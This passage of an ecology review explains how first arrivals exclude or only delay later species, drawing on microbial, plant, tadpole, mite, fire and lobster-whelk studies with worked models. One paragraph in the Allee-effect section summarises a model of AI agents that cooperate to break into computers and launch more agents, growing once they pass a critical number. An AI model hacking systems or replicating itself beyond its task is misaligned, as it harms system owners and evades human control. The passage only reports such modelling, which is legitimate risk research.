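Dubinkina, Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities*, modelled communities in which each microbe uses one carbon source and one nitrogen source. Whichever source is scarcer, relative to the microbe's ability to use it, sets its growth rate. The smallest version has two carbon sources, two nitrogen sources and four species, one for each combination. The species form two pairs, each using all four nutrients, and under some supply rates either pair can exclude the other.

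In an earlier version of the model, described in *Alternative stable states in a model of microbial community* (Dubinkina, Fridman and colleagues, 2018), an outsider can invade only if it is a better competitor for both of its nutrients than any resident whose growth those nutrients limit. This is much like having to pass the R* test twice, so an outsider that is excellent at one nutrient and mediocre at the other may fail. With nine sources of each nutrient and a pool of 81 species, Dubinkina and colleagues counted 81,004 communities that no outsider from the pool could invade.

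Very few of those communities are possible under any one set of supply rates. Dubinkina and colleagues tried a million combinations of supply rates in a version of the model with 36 species and six sources each of carbon and nitrogen. About 6 percent of the combinations allowed more than one stable community. The share rose to roughly 15 percent when the supplies of carbon and nitrogen were in balance with what the species used. If there is far more nitrogen than the species can use, only carbon limits growth, so each carbon source goes to the best competitor for it and only one stable community is possible.

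In the model, alternative stable states also require the species to use carbon and nitrogen in different ratios. Dubinkina and colleagues used measured ratios to estimate that alternative states would occur under about 1 percent of supply rates for gut microbes, 3 percent for marine phytoplankton and 10 percent for microbes in grassland leaf litter. These are rough figures from the four-species version, but they suggest that competition for nutrients rarely excludes latecomers permanently.

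Differences in resource supply among patches might also keep the losing species in the region. If species reach empty patches in proportion to how common they are in the region, the more common species wins more and more patches, and priority effects can eventually remove all the others. Wittmann and Fukami (2018) describe a model by Shurin and others in which this doesn't happen. Patches differ in their relative supply of two essential resources, and arrival order matters only where the supply is fairly balanced.

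### Holding space

Space differs from other resources because a latecomer often cannot take it little by little. A tree or a barnacle may hold its spot until it dies, even if a better competitor lands beside it. The long-run outcome depends on which species fills the vacant spot.

Ecologists often model competition for space as a lottery in which the offspring of all adults compete for each vacant site. Suppose 5 percent of adults die each year and a latecomer produces 10 percent more successful offspring per adult than the resident. While latecomers are rare, each year they gain 0.05 × 1.1 new adults per existing adult and lose 0.05 to death, so their numbers grow by 0.5 percent a year and double about every 140 years. The resident therefore delays them but does not keep them out.

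If only 4 percent of residents die each year, the latecomer's growth rate becomes 0.04 × 1.1 − 0.05, or −0.6 percent, and it dies out. But the resident species, which lives longer, would also increase from rarity if it arrived second. In this lottery, the species whose adults produce the greatest number of successful offspring over their lifetimes wins, regardless of arrival order. A first arrival can keep its space for good only if being common gives it a larger share of the vacancies than its share of the offspring.

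An experiment in a Brazilian marina illustrates how much an early arrival's hold on space depends on its staying alive. Vieira, Flores and Dias (2018), in *Persistence and space preemption explain species‐specific founder effects*, glued four small colonies of a single animal species onto each of 72 plastic panels, then hung the panels in the sea and let other animals settle. The founder species were a soft, flat sea squirt and two bryozoans (colonial filter feeders), one that forms a hard crust and one that grows upright like a small bush.

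The sea squirt and the crust are both flat species that cover space well. But many sea squirt colonies died, and after five months their panels looked like panels that had started bare. The crust survived and spread, and its panels ended up with fewer species and a different mix. The bushy bryozoan, which does not cover much space, made little difference.

Vieira and colleagues also varied the head start, using colonies either 10 to 15 or 20 to 30 days old, and found no effect of colony size. But even the larger colonies covered only about 5 percent of a panel, so we can infer little from this comparison about a founder that has already filled the site. Five months is also too short to show whether the crust would have kept its space once the first colonies died.

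### Prairie plants inhibit their own kind

In *Community assembly and invasion*, Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003) looked for preemption in 147 prairie plots in Minnesota. They added seed of 27 species to plots that had been sown three years earlier with 1 to 24 other species. They sorted the plants into four guilds, groups of species that use resources in similar ways: cool-season grasses, warm-season grasses, legumes and other broad-leaved plants. Under the rival hypothesis, neutral theory, all species are equal competitors, so a newcomer's success would not depend on how much it resembled the residents.

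Two years later, newcomers covered less ground where residents of their own guild were more abundant. All newcomers also did worse in plots that already held more guilds. Introduced legumes, for example, covered 10 percent of the ground in plots with one resident guild and 3 percent in plots with all four.

Soil nitrate levels suggest that resource use was a cause. In midsummer, plots of warm-season grasses held about a third as much nitrate as plots of legumes, and warm-season grasses were the only residents that significantly inhibited every guild. Newcomers as a whole also grew better where residents had left more nitrate, light and bare ground.

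The evidence that each guild most strongly inhibits newcomers of its own kind is mixed. The cover of resident warm-season grasses was about as strongly correlated with newcomers of the same guild (−0.48) as with broad-leaved newcomers (−0.47). Resident legumes showed no significant correlations. But a second test, based on each guild's share of total cover, found the expected pattern in all four guilds.

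Fargione and colleagues nevertheless concluded that every guild could invade established plots. They suggest that warm-season grasses take nitrogen in summer, cool-season grasses take it earlier, many broad-leaved plants take it from deeper soil, and legumes get it from the air. If so, each guild mostly uses up its own supply of nitrogen, as in the two-resource example that ends in coexistence. Within a guild, one species might still exclude another. The experiment cannot show this, or that order mattered at all, because the residents came first in every plot.

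### Tadpoles and the algae they eat

Some leopard frog tadpoles spend the winter in a pond and are still there when southern toads lay their eggs in spring. Both kinds of tadpole eat algae, so the frog tadpoles might harm the toad tadpoles simply by eating the food first. Hernandez and Chalcraft (2010), in *Synergy between mechanisms operating at different times drive priority effects*, tested this in artificial ponds by varying when the frog tadpoles were present.

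When overwintered frog tadpoles were in the pond through both winter and spring, fewer toads survived, and the survivors were smaller when they left the water. The tadpoles' size alone did not explain this harm, because large, overwintered tadpoles added only in spring had no effect on the toads. Newly hatched tadpoles had no effect either. The toads' lower weight seems to have come from something the frogs did to the pond before the toads arrived, while toad survival fell only when frogs were present in both seasons.

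Overwintered frog tadpoles harm the Southern toad tadpoles that arrive later, and both eat algae, but a shortage of algae may not be the cause. Algae became scarcer in ponds where frog tadpoles had lived through winter and spring. However, according to Hernandez, in *Priority effects of overwintered Rana tadpoles on larval Southern toad*, the difference appeared only late in the spring, which suggests that some other winter process harmed the toads.

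In *Legacy effects in temporally separated tadpole species*, a 2023 experiment, the last American toad tadpoles had turned into toads at least eight days before bullfrog tadpoles were added to the tanks, so the two never competed directly. The bullfrogs still grew less well, although just as many survived. Ecologists call such an effect a legacy, a change to the environment that remains after the species that caused it has gone. The likely reason is that the toad tadpoles had eaten the algae, but nobody measured the algae at the time. If so, the effect should fade as the algae grow back.

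### When the weaker spider mite arrives first

*Specific sequence of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche pre-emption* (2022) describes the spider mite experiment that predicted coexistence when the weaker competitor arrived first. The researchers also recorded which leaves each species used. Both mites prefer the younger, more nutritious leaves. In one set of boxes, the researchers gave ten females of one species a 48-hour head start over ten of the other, then counted their descendants.

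When the weaker species came first, the stronger one shifted away from some of the leaves it preferred. A competition model that the researchers fitted to the counts predicted that the two would coexist in this case, but that the stronger species would exclude the weaker if the stronger arrived first or both arrived together. Both species suppress the plant's defences, which could have helped whichever came second, but neither did better after the other, so the use of space is the more likely explanation.

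The prediction is based on only two generations. The model assumes that competition stays as strong as it is after a 48-hour head start, although leaves die and new ones grow, and the first colonists' descendants may not keep the best places. The weaker species might renew its advantage each year, since it tolerates cold better and could reach plants earlier in spring, but field surveys would be needed to find out whether it does.

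*Competition for food affects the strength of reproductive interference* (Cruz, 2025) later separated the two processes in closely related spider mites. Reproductive interference occurs when mating attempts between species reduce the number of offspring. Models of the two mite species with food competition alone predicted that the same species would always lose. Models with reproductive interference alone predicted a priority effect that favoured the weaker competitor for food.

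## When does changing the environment shut latecomers out?

A resident that only uses up a single resource usually loses to a latecomer that can live on less of it. A resident that also changes the site may keep that latecomer out, but only if the change favours the resident over the latecomer.

Suppose two plants compete for the same ground, and on unchanged soil the latecomer's growth rate is higher than the resident's by 0.1 per year. The resident then changes the soil in a way that raises its own growth rate by 0.3 and the latecomer's by 0.1. The latecomer grows better than it did before, but its growth rate is now 0.1 lower than the resident's, so its share of the ground shrinks. Only the difference between the two gains matters:

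| Who gains more | Resident's gain | Latecomer's gain | Latecomer's growth rate minus resident's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | The first arrival keeps the site |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | The latecomer wins in either order |
| The latecomer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The latecomer wins in either order, and faster |

When the resident gains more from the change than the latecomer does, being common helps it, which is called positive frequency dependence. If the change grows in proportion to p, the share of the ground the resident covers, the resident's growth rate minus the latecomer's is −0.1 + 0.2p, so the resident gains ground if it covers more than half the site and loses ground if it covers less. The effect keeps the latecomer out only if it is strong enough. If the difference in gains is only 0.05, the formula becomes −0.1 + 0.05p, which is negative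 however much ground the resident covers, so the change slows the latecomer without stopping it.

When both species gain equally, the resident still grows more slowly by 0.1, whatever share of the ground it holds, so the change doesn't affect which one wins. A legume would be in this position if all the nitrogen it fixed leaked into the soil and its neighbours could use it just as easily. Real legumes use some of that nitrogen directly. In Hawaii, an introduced nitrogen-fixing tree, *Myrica faya*, raised the available nitrogen in forest soil. The tree itself benefited most, according to *Niche construction in the light of niche theory* (Kylafis and Loreau, 2011).

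When the latecomer gains more from the changed environment than the resident does, the resident loses ground faster the more widely it has spread. In the example, the latecomer's numbers relative to the resident's double about every 2.3 years, compared with every 7 years on unchanged soil. This can drive succession, in which one community replaces another. It can also allow coexistence. If the resident instead had the higher growth rate on unchanged soil, by 0.1, the same change would let each species grow faster than the other when rare.

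A resident's changes to the environment can also let in species that could not have lived at the site before. Arrival order still matters, because these latecomers need the resident to come first, but the resident helps them establish.

When a species improves its environment, which species gains more can depend on what limits each of them. Kylafis and Loreau modelled two species that share a food supply and a predator, one limited mainly by food and the other mainly by the predator. If the predator-limited species makes food more plentiful, it helps its rival survive in conditions that would otherwise be too poor. If the food-limited species does so, competition becomes stronger and the two can coexist in a narrower range of conditions. Making food more plentiful can therefore weaken or strengthen a species' hold on a site.

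### Fire

Fire can favour the plants that spread it if it harms their rivals more than it harms them. On the eastern slopes of the Patagonian Andes, tall forests of the southern beech *Nothofagus pumilio* stand next to dense shrublands two to five metres high. In *Positive fire feedbacks contribute to shifts from Nothofagus pumilio forests*, Paritsis, Veblen and Holz (2015) describe how each kind of vegetation maintains the conditions that suit it.

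The beech canopy shades the ground and keeps the air below it cool and moist. There are few fine twigs and leaves near the ground, and a gap separates them from the crowns above, so a small fire has little fuel to carry it into the canopy. These forests normally burn only in years of extreme drought.

When a severe fire kills the canopy, sunlight warms and dries the ground. Shrubs and bamboo resprout and form a continuous layer of fine fuel from the ground upwards. The next fire can then start in a less extreme drought. It kills the young beeches, which can only come back from seed, while the shrubs and bamboo resprout again.

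To test parts of this account, Paritsis and colleagues visited the sites of 13 severe fires 14 to 29 years after the burns. They estimated the amount of fine fuel at different heights and recorded summer temperature and humidity. Unburned forest had less fuel near the ground than shrubland. The burned sites were warmer and drier than the unburned forest and more often crossed the temperature and humidity thresholds that accompany wildfires in the region. Fukami and colleagues cite this work for their example of fire-adapted plants that drop dry litter, although Paritsis and colleagues measured all fine plant material, dead or alive.

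Pausas (2015), in a commentary on the study, treats the forest and the shrubland as alternative stable states. The evidence for the feedback is good, but it is less clear that the shrubs would exclude the beech permanently. Paritsis and colleagues compared sites with different histories and did not follow the same sites through repeated fires. Cattle use was also heavier in the burned forests that became shrubland than at the other sites, which may have held back the trees.

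Beech seeds also rarely travel more than a few tens of metres from the forest edge, so beech may be missing from a shrubland simply because no seed has reached it. At six sites, all within 60 metres of unburned forest, many young beeches had grown back after the fire. Whether they keep that ground probably depends on whether another fire comes before they mature.

Kitzberger, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Fire–vegetation feedbacks and alternative states*, found similar feedbacks in temperate forests with very different human histories. But elsewhere a fire makes the next one less likely. Tepley (2018), in *Influences of fire vegetation feedbacks and post-fire recovery rates on forest*, points out that after severe fires, boreal and subalpine conifer forests can give way to deciduous plants that burn less easily, so these plants do not hold the site by promoting fire.

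### Soil microbes

Plants change the microbes in the soil around them through their roots and fallen leaves, and those microbes then affect how well plants grow. Ecologists call this plant-soil feedback. It is positive if the microbes favour the plant that built them up over its rival, and negative if they favour the rival. For example, a plant may build up fungi that help it take up nutrients, or fungi that attack its roots.

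Kandlikar, in *Quantifying soil microbial effects on plant species coexistence*, reviews a model of this process that Bever and others published in 1997. Plant 1 builds up microbial community A, and plant 2 builds up community B. The effect of community A on the growth rate of plant 1 is m₁A, its effect on plant 2 is m₂A, and so on. Each plant's growth rate when it is rare, compared with that of the resident, is:

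Plant 1 arriving among plant 2: m₁B − m₂B

Plant 2 arriving among plant 1: m₂A − m₁A

The first arrival keeps the site if both are negative, meaning that each plant does better than its rival in the soil it has changed. Ecologists often report a single number instead:

I = (m₁A + m₂B) − (m₁B + m₂A)

Feedback is positive when I is above zero. But I is just the sum of the two growth rates with its sign reversed, so it can hide a large difference between them. Kandlikar gives two examples in which I is −0.29 but the outcomes differ. Reversing the sign of every effect in those examples gives two cases of positive feedback:

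| I | Growth of plant 1 among plant 2 | Growth of plant 2 among plant 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 | The plants coexist |
| −0.29 | −0.02 | 0.31 | Plant 2 wins in either order |
| 0.29 | −0.13 | −0.16 | The first arrival keeps the site |
| 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.31 | Plant 1 wins in either order |

In Kandlikar's simulations with randomly chosen effects, only about half the pairs with negative feedback coexisted. By symmetry, about half the pairs with positive feedback should show priority effects, and in the other half the same plant should win whichever arrives first. Real plants may not follow these proportions. The model also leaves out competition for light and nutrients, which could change the result for any pair.

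In *Microbe-mediated plant-soil feedback causes historical contingency effects in plant community assembly*, Kardol, Cornips and colleagues (2007) tested negative feedback in plants that colonise abandoned farmland in the Netherlands. They filled containers with soil from a maize field and planted six early species, three grasses and three broad-leaved plants. Some containers held 25 seedlings of one species, which produced "home" soil for that species. Others held five seedlings of each of the other five species, which produced "foreign" soil for the species left out.

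After two months, Kardol and colleagues cut the plants and replanted the soil. Each early species grew in its home soil and in foreign soil, either alone or with four species that usually arrive later in succession. Two months later, they weighed the shoots and calculated:

feedback = 100 × (weight in home soil − weight in foreign soil) / weight in foreign soil

On average, the early species weighed 16.8 percent less in home soil when each grew alone and 67.1 percent less when they grew with the later species. Only three of the six did significantly worse in home soil when alone, but all six did when grown with the later species. A likely reason is that plants in a single-species container compete only with others that the soil has slowed just as much. In a mixed container, less affected neighbours can take the light and nutrients that the slowed plants fail to use.

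Kardol and colleagues think it unlikely that the home soil had run out of the nutrients that species needed, partly because containers that produced more plant matter in the first round did not produce less in the second. To test the role of microbes directly, they washed them out of the home soils, passed the liquid through fine sieves and added it to sterilised soil. Five of the six species grew worse with microbes from their own soil than with microbes from other species' soil. Field pansy, for instance, weighed about 65 percent less with its own microbes but was unaffected by the others. The exception was Canadian horseweed, the only non-native species in the experiment.

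These early plants therefore made their sites worse for themselves, which should speed up their replacement. The two later grasses also grew less well in soil where early grasses had grown than in soil where early broad-leaved plants had grown, so a first arrival can lose a site and still influence which species dominates next. It is unclear how long this influence would last, because the experiment ran for only four months and no later species consistently disappeared because of the soil's history.

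### Acidity

Bacteria make it possible to follow a feedback over many generations in a few days. In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, Ratzke and Gore (2018) grew 119 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil on glucose and urea. Nearly all of them changed the pH, the measure of how acidic or alkaline their surroundings were. Ratzke and Gore then chose four laboratory species that differed in which way they shifted the pH and in which pH they preferred:

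| Species | Shifts its surroundings towards | Grows or survives better in |
|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus plantarum* | Acid | Acid |
| *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* | Alkaline | Alkaline |
| *Pseudomonas veronii* | Alkaline | Acid |
| *Serratia marcescens* | Acid | Alkaline |

*Lactobacillus* and *Corynebacterium* each change the pH in a way that helps themselves and harms the other. If they are equally good at changing it, the pH moves towards the level that suits whichever is more numerous. That species then grows faster and shifts the pH further, while its rival grows more slowly or dies.

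Ratzke and Gore mixed the two species in proportions from 1 to 99 percent and moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium every day. Whichever species started more common drove the other extinct. When the researchers left out the glucose and urea, the pH stayed about the same and the two species coexisted. This is strong evidence that the change in pH caused the exclusion, although leaving out glucose and urea also removed the bacteria's main food. The experiment varied starting proportions, not arrival times, so it tests only the effect of a head start in numbers. Ecologists have proposed that bacteria in flower nectar keep out yeasts in a similar way.

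Species that shift the pH away from their own preference do not protect themselves. *Pseudomonas* made its medium so alkaline that it died out, which Ratzke and Gore call ecological suicide. When it shared the medium with *Lactobacillus*, both died. Adding a buffer, which resists changes in pH, saved *Pseudomonas*, and it then outcompeted *Lactobacillus*. In this pair, *Pseudomonas* was more likely to keep the site when it changed the environment less.

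In a medium with a starting pH of 10.2, *Lactobacillus* died when alone but survived when *Serratia* was there to make the medium more acidic.

### When rivals share the benefit

Some improvements to the environment take effort that an organism could have put into growing or reproducing. In *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*, Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009) studied how organisms divide their investment between improving the environment and reproducing or growing. "Niche construction" is a common name for organisms changing their environment, often to their own advantage. But a rival may be able to use an improvement without helping to make it.

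Suppose a resident species improves its site in a way that raises every species' growth rate by 0.3 per year, but making the improvement lowers the resident's own growth rate by 0.05. A latecomer that makes no improvement but is otherwise equal grows faster by 0.05 per year, so its numbers relative to the resident's double about every 14 years. A larger improvement would not help the resident compete, because the latecomer would gain just as much from it. To avoid being outgrown, the resident needs to gain at least 0.05 more from the improved site than the latecomer does.

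A species that improves its environment can shut latecomers out by keeping them away from the improvement. An animal that digs a burrow can occupy it immediately, and social spiders and their offspring can keep a web to themselves. Anemonefish are less successful. Kylafis and Loreau describe how these fish help the sea anemones they live in to spread but cannot defend all the new space, which lets in competing damselfish.

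A resident can also be better than its rivals at using the environment it has improved. In *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, Tanaka models whether this advantage can last as organisms evolve. When the ability to improve the environment and the ability to exploit the improvement evolved separately, mutants that exploited it well but did nothing to maintain it took over. The improvement persisted only when the two abilities were closely linked, for example because the same gene affected both. A mutant that stopped contributing then also became worse at using the improved environment.

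Many changes to the environment take no extra energy because they are by-products of something the organism does anyway. According to *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, many authors exclude these by-products and reserve the term "niche construction" for traits that evolved to improve the environment. The distinction matters for keeping out latecomers mainly because of this difference in energy use. *Lactobacillus* produces lactic acid as it gets energy from sugar, so a strain that stopped making the acid would not save energy. But a latecomer that tolerates acid can still share the site.

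A change that at first benefits the species that made it may also benefit that species' enemies. Red wood ants build warm, moist nests that are rich in organic matter. Kylafis and Loreau point out that these conditions also favour microbes, which may expose the ants to more disease.

### How long a changed site stays closed

If a drought or disease kills the residents, the changes they made may keep latecomers out for a while. Suppose a plant has left a toxin in the soil at eight times the level a latecomer can tolerate, and the amount halves every two years. It falls to four times the tolerable level after two years, twice that level after four, and exactly that level after six. The site stays closed for six years. In general:

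years closed = h × log₂(L/T)

Here h is the time the harmful condition takes to halve, L is its level when the residents disappear, and T is the highest level the latecomer tolerates. Doubling the amount of toxin the residents leave would keep the site closed for only two more years, whereas doubling the time the toxin takes to halve would double the closure to 12 years. Slow decay therefore keeps latecomers out for longer than a strong initial effect does.

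A resource that refills quickly gives almost no such protection. Suppose the residents have reduced a nutrient to 10 percent of its normal level, the latecomer needs 20 percent, and half of the shortfall refills every week. The shortfall only has to shrink from 90 to 80 percent, which takes a little over a day. If half the shortfall took ten years to refill, the site would stay closed for about 20 months. The delay depends on how fast the condition recovers, regardless of whether it is a resource or a toxin.

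The six closed years help the residents only if they tolerate the toxin better than the latecomer does and their seeds or offspring can return before other species do. In Kardol and colleagues' experiment, the soil was worse for most of the early species than for some of their competitors. A long-lasting soil effect like that would delay the residents' return.

With a halving time of two years, the soil loses about 29 percent of its toxin each year, which the living residents must replace to maintain the level. If each plant adds a fixed amount per year, the long-run level is proportional to the number of plants. A full population that maintains eight times the level the latecomer can tolerate can therefore shrink to just over an eighth of its size and still keep the latecomer out. If the toxin decayed faster, the same plants would maintain a lower level, and losing fewer of them would be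 enough to let the latecomer in.

Latecomers can also shorten the time they are shut out. One that tolerates twice as much toxin can enter after four years instead of six. Another might break the toxin down, but a few individuals may not be able to do so fast enough to survive. Ratzke and Gore saw this problem when they put *Corynebacterium* into a medium that was too acidic for it. Large populations made the medium alkaline enough to survive, while small ones died out. With ten times as much buffer, survival required an even larger population. Buffering should therefore make it harder for a latecomer to reverse a resident's changes, although it also makes those changes harder for the resident to produce.

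## What can turn a temporary resource advantage into a lasting one?

When two species compete for one resource, a latecomer with a lower R* should eventually displace the resident. That prediction assumes that a few latecomers multiply as readily as many would, and that the resident doesn't improve in the meantime. If either assumption fails, the resident may keep the better competitor out permanently instead of only delaying it.

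### Groups too small to grow

A species with an Allee effect grows more slowly, or shrinks, when it is rare. Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024), in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, add this effect to the Lotka-Volterra model:

dX/dt = rX[(X − a)(1 − X) − αY]

Here X is the latecomer's density as a share of the maximum the site can support, r sets how fast the latecomer can grow, and a is the strength of the Allee effect. The term αY is the harm a competitor at density Y does to the latecomer.

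Suppose the threshold a is 0.2 and the site is empty. A group that arrives at a density of 0.1 has a growth rate per individual of r(0.1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1), or −0.09r, so it dies out. A group that arrives at a density of 0.3 has a rate of 0.07r and grows until it fills the site.

A resident that takes some of the latecomer's food lowers this whole growth curve, which raises the threshold:

| Harm from the resident (αY) | Density the latecomers must exceed | Density they then reach |
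|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| More than 0.16 | No density is enough | They die out |

A group that arrives at a density of 0.25 would therefore establish on empty ground but die out where the resident's effect is 0.07. These figures apply if the resident's density stays the same while the latecomers try to establish.

A resident can also create a minimum density for latecomers where there was none. Populations of some species grow slowly when rare but don't shrink, which ecologists call a weak Allee effect. The model represents this with a negative value of a. If a is −0.3, even a single individual can found a population on empty ground. But if a resident subtracts 0.4 from the latecomers' per-capita growth rate, they decline unless they arrive at a density above 0.2.

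Lopes and colleagues looked for alternative stable states among five bacteria and a yeast that can live in the human respiratory tract. They grew the six species together and moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh broth every day for five days. Each of four species drove the other five extinct in all six replicates when it started with 95 percent of the cells. When those four were grown in pairs, whichever species started with 99 percent of the cells won.

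Lopes and colleagues tested whether mutual harm was the explanation, as in Ratzke and Gore's experiment with acidity, by filtering the cells out of used broth and growing the other species in it. Broth from *Moraxella catarrhalis* strongly inhibited the others, but broth from the other three mostly helped their competitors grow. The team then grew each of the four species alone from different starting densities. All but the yeast showed an Allee effect. Two species of *Staphylococcus* grew more slowly when sparse, and *Moraxella* died out below about 100,000 cells per millilitre.

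Adding the nutrient glutamate removed the Allee effect in both *Staphylococcus* species and lowered the minimum density *Moraxella* needed to grow. The number of stable communities fell from four to two, each with two coexisting species. This is good evidence that poor growth at low density helped cause the exclusion, although the added glutamate could also have changed how the species competed.

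The experiment by Lopes and colleagues is weaker evidence that residents exclude latecomers by using up food. The other species helped *Moraxella* grow from below its usual threshold, though *Moraxella* still lost when it started as 1 percent of a pair. The researchers also varied the starting proportions rather than the arrival times.

Bacteria may also form alternative communities because their cells switch between foods. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* reports that three gut species formed different communities depending on their history, both in a model and in the laboratory. In the model, this happened because switching foods changed how strongly cells competed with the other species.

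In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a population of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, which collaborate to break into computers and start more agents. Larger groups succeed more often, and this produces a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. In one example with assumed values, a population of 16 agents would decline, but one of more than about 463 would grow. The model has no rival population, so it doesn't include any effect of arrival order.

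### Whelks that eat lobsters

A resident species may also keep out small groups of latecomers by killing them. Malgas and Marcus are islands four kilometres apart off the west coast of South Africa. In the 1980s, rock lobsters made up about 70 percent of the seabed biomass around Malgas. They ate whelks (predatory sea snails) and ate young mussels before the mussels could form beds. Marcus had large mussel beds and almost no lobsters, and whelks there reached 289 per square metre, compared with 54 at Malgas.

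Barkai and McQuaid (1988), in *Predator-Prey Role Reversal in a Marine Benthic Ecosystem*, asked why lobsters did not return to Marcus although food was plentiful. They first kept eight lobsters in cages there, and all survived for more than nine months, so the water itself was suitable. They then released 1,000 tagged lobsters from Malgas and gave them concrete blocks for shelter. Whelks attacked immediately, and a week later the researchers could find no live lobsters.

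Tagging might have injured the lobsters and drawn the whelks to them, so Barkai and McQuaid repeated the release five times with about 20 untagged lobsters. The lobsters could escape briefly by swimming, but more whelks attached themselves each time a lobster touched the bottom. On average, more than 300 whelks killed each lobster within 15 minutes.

Marcus has enough whelks to do this partly because food is abundant there. The whelks eat damaged and dying mussels but can't attack healthy ones, and the mussels filter their food from the water, so neither population destroys its own food supply. At Malgas, the lobsters prevent mussel beds from forming and keep most whelks scarce. One whelk species survives there partly because a crust of bryozoans on its shell deters the lobsters. In a feeding trial, whelks of this species with the crust made up 6 percent of those eaten, while whelks whose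 shells the researchers had cleaned made up 43 percent.

Local fishermen told Barkai and McQuaid that the two islands had similar numbers of lobsters until about 20 years earlier. A period of low oxygen in the early 1970s may have killed the lobsters at Marcus, but nobody knows whether it did. If it did, the whelks only had to become numerous before the lobsters came back, rather than defeat an established lobster population.

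Barkai and McQuaid followed the two communities for four years and deliberately left open whether they were alternative stable states. According to Discover's *When Snails Attack*, surveys in 2016 still found many lobsters at Malgas, though fewer than before. At Marcus they found many whelks but no lobsters. These later surveys are much stronger evidence of lasting exclusion than the four-year study, although they cover only one pair of islands.

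The outcome also depends on what the lobsters find when they arrive. *Temporal changes in kelp forest benthic communities following an invasion* reports that the same lobster species moved into kelp forest and transformed it. Herbivores declined by 99.3 percent and sea urchins almost disappeared, even though they were there before the lobsters.

### Long-lived adults and scarce seeds

A plant that holds its space until it dies usually only delays a better competitor. DeMalach, Shnerb and Fukami (2021) describe an exception in *Alternative States in Plant Communities Driven by a Life-History Trade-Off*. They simulated an annual and a perennial grassland species on 10,000 cells, each with room for one adult. Between 80 and 99 percent of adult perennials survived each year and kept their cells. All the annuals died each year, but their seedlings were better at winning vacant cells.

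If n annual seeds and m perennial seeds land in a vacant cell, the annual wins it with this probability:

Cn/(Cn + m)

C is the number of perennial seeds that one annual seed is worth. An example from DeMalach and colleagues' simplified version of the model shows how arrival order can matter. In this example, C is 2, each annual produces three viable seeds, each perennial produces 1.2, and 70 percent of perennials survive each year.

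Real seeds land at random, and as a result each annual among established perennials leaves only about 0.9 successors a year, so the annuals die out. About 30 percent of vacant cells receive no perennial seed, so the annual's competitive strength gives it no advantage there, and a seed can win only one cell however strong it is. If seeds spread perfectly evenly, each annual would leave 1.5 successors a year, and the annuals would win whichever species came first.

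In a field of annuals, by contrast, 95 percent of cells receive at least one annual seed. A rare perennial's seeds almost always face stronger competitors, and each perennial leaves on average about 0.97 plants the next year, including itself if it survives. Neither species can therefore invade the other. The annuals win only if they start with more than about 45 percent of the cells.

This effect depends on seeds being scarce. With hundreds of seeds per plant, the number landing in each cell is close to the average, and the annuals in this example would win whichever species arrived first. In the full simulations, lasting exclusion by the first arrival required both low seed numbers and an advantage for annual seedlings.

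DeMalach and colleagues ran each combination of traits twice to separate lasting exclusion from delay, with annuals starting in 10 percent of the cells in the first run and 90 percent in the second. They counted a priority effect if annuals made up less than half of the community in the first run and more than half in the second. The communities had settled by year 1,000, so the researchers treated any remaining difference as stable.

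| Year | Share of trait combinations with a priority effect |
|---|---|
| 30 | 37 percent |
| 100 | 16 percent |
| 1,000 | About 8 percent |

Most of the priority effects visible after 30 years only delayed the eventual winner. In one set of simulations, when 95 percent of adult perennials survived each year, the starting proportions of annuals and perennials permanently decided which group won. When 99 percent survived, the perennials eventually won from either starting mix, but the annuals could dominate for decades first.

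The percentages do not show how often this happens in real grassland, because DeMalach and colleagues found no data on how much better annual seedlings compete and instead tried values of C from 1 to 30. Many grassland plants produce more than 1,000 seeds each, probably too many for the mechanism to work if most of them could grow. But disease, seed-eating animals and unsuitable ground destroy or waste most seeds, so the number that could grow may be low, especially in harsh places. The model also leaves out dormant seeds. The team suspects that annual seeds able to wait in the soil until a perennial died would make stable exclusion less likely but could prolong the delay.

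### Adapting before competitors arrive

A resident that arrives early has more time to adapt to the site. Urban and De Meester (2009), in *Community monopolization*, simulated this as a race between the resident's adaptation and the arrival of competitors. Two equally good competitors each had a home patch, and a third patch with different conditions was empty. Each patch could hold 1,000 individuals, and individuals survived better the more closely an inherited trait matched local conditions. One species reached the empty patch up to 200 time steps before the other.

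In simulations without evolution, the first species usually dominated after 5,000 time steps, but chance often reversed the result. When both species could evolve, the first arrival dominated much more reliably, even with a head start of only five to ten time steps. As the residents adapted, more of them survived, which left fewer vacancies for latecomers and more residents in which further useful mutations could arise. Latecomers were still adapted to their home patch.

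When only one species could evolve, it dominated the new patch even if it arrived second. The other species survived too poorly there to fill the patch, leaving room for the evolving species to adapt. Arriving first therefore helped a species only if it could adapt during its head start.

A latecomer that is already adapted to the site is harder to keep out. Suppose its growth rate is initially 0.2 per generation higher than the resident's, and the resident narrows the gap by 0.01 each generation. A latecomer that arrives in generation 10 has an advantage of 0.1. By generation 20 the gap has closed, and the latecomer's numbers relative to the resident's have risen by only about 65 percent. If it arrived as a few individuals among thousands, it is still so rare that chance will probably eliminate it. But if the resident can only match the latecomer's growth rate, nothing actively keeps the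 latecomer out.

Leibold (2019) describes a similar process across a landscape where disturbances keep emptying patches. Early colonists often adapt fast enough to stop better-adapted species from establishing. Over many rounds of colonisation, the species' niches become more alike across the region.

Frequent immigration can prevent monopolization. When Urban and De Meester let the better disperser arrive first, it won only below a certain dispersal rate. Above that rate, genes from relatives that kept arriving from its home patch swamped its adaptation to the new one, and the poorer disperser took over. The poorer disperser won across more of the range they tested than monopolization did. They still expect monopolization to be common, because most natural populations seem to exchange few enough migrants to allow it.

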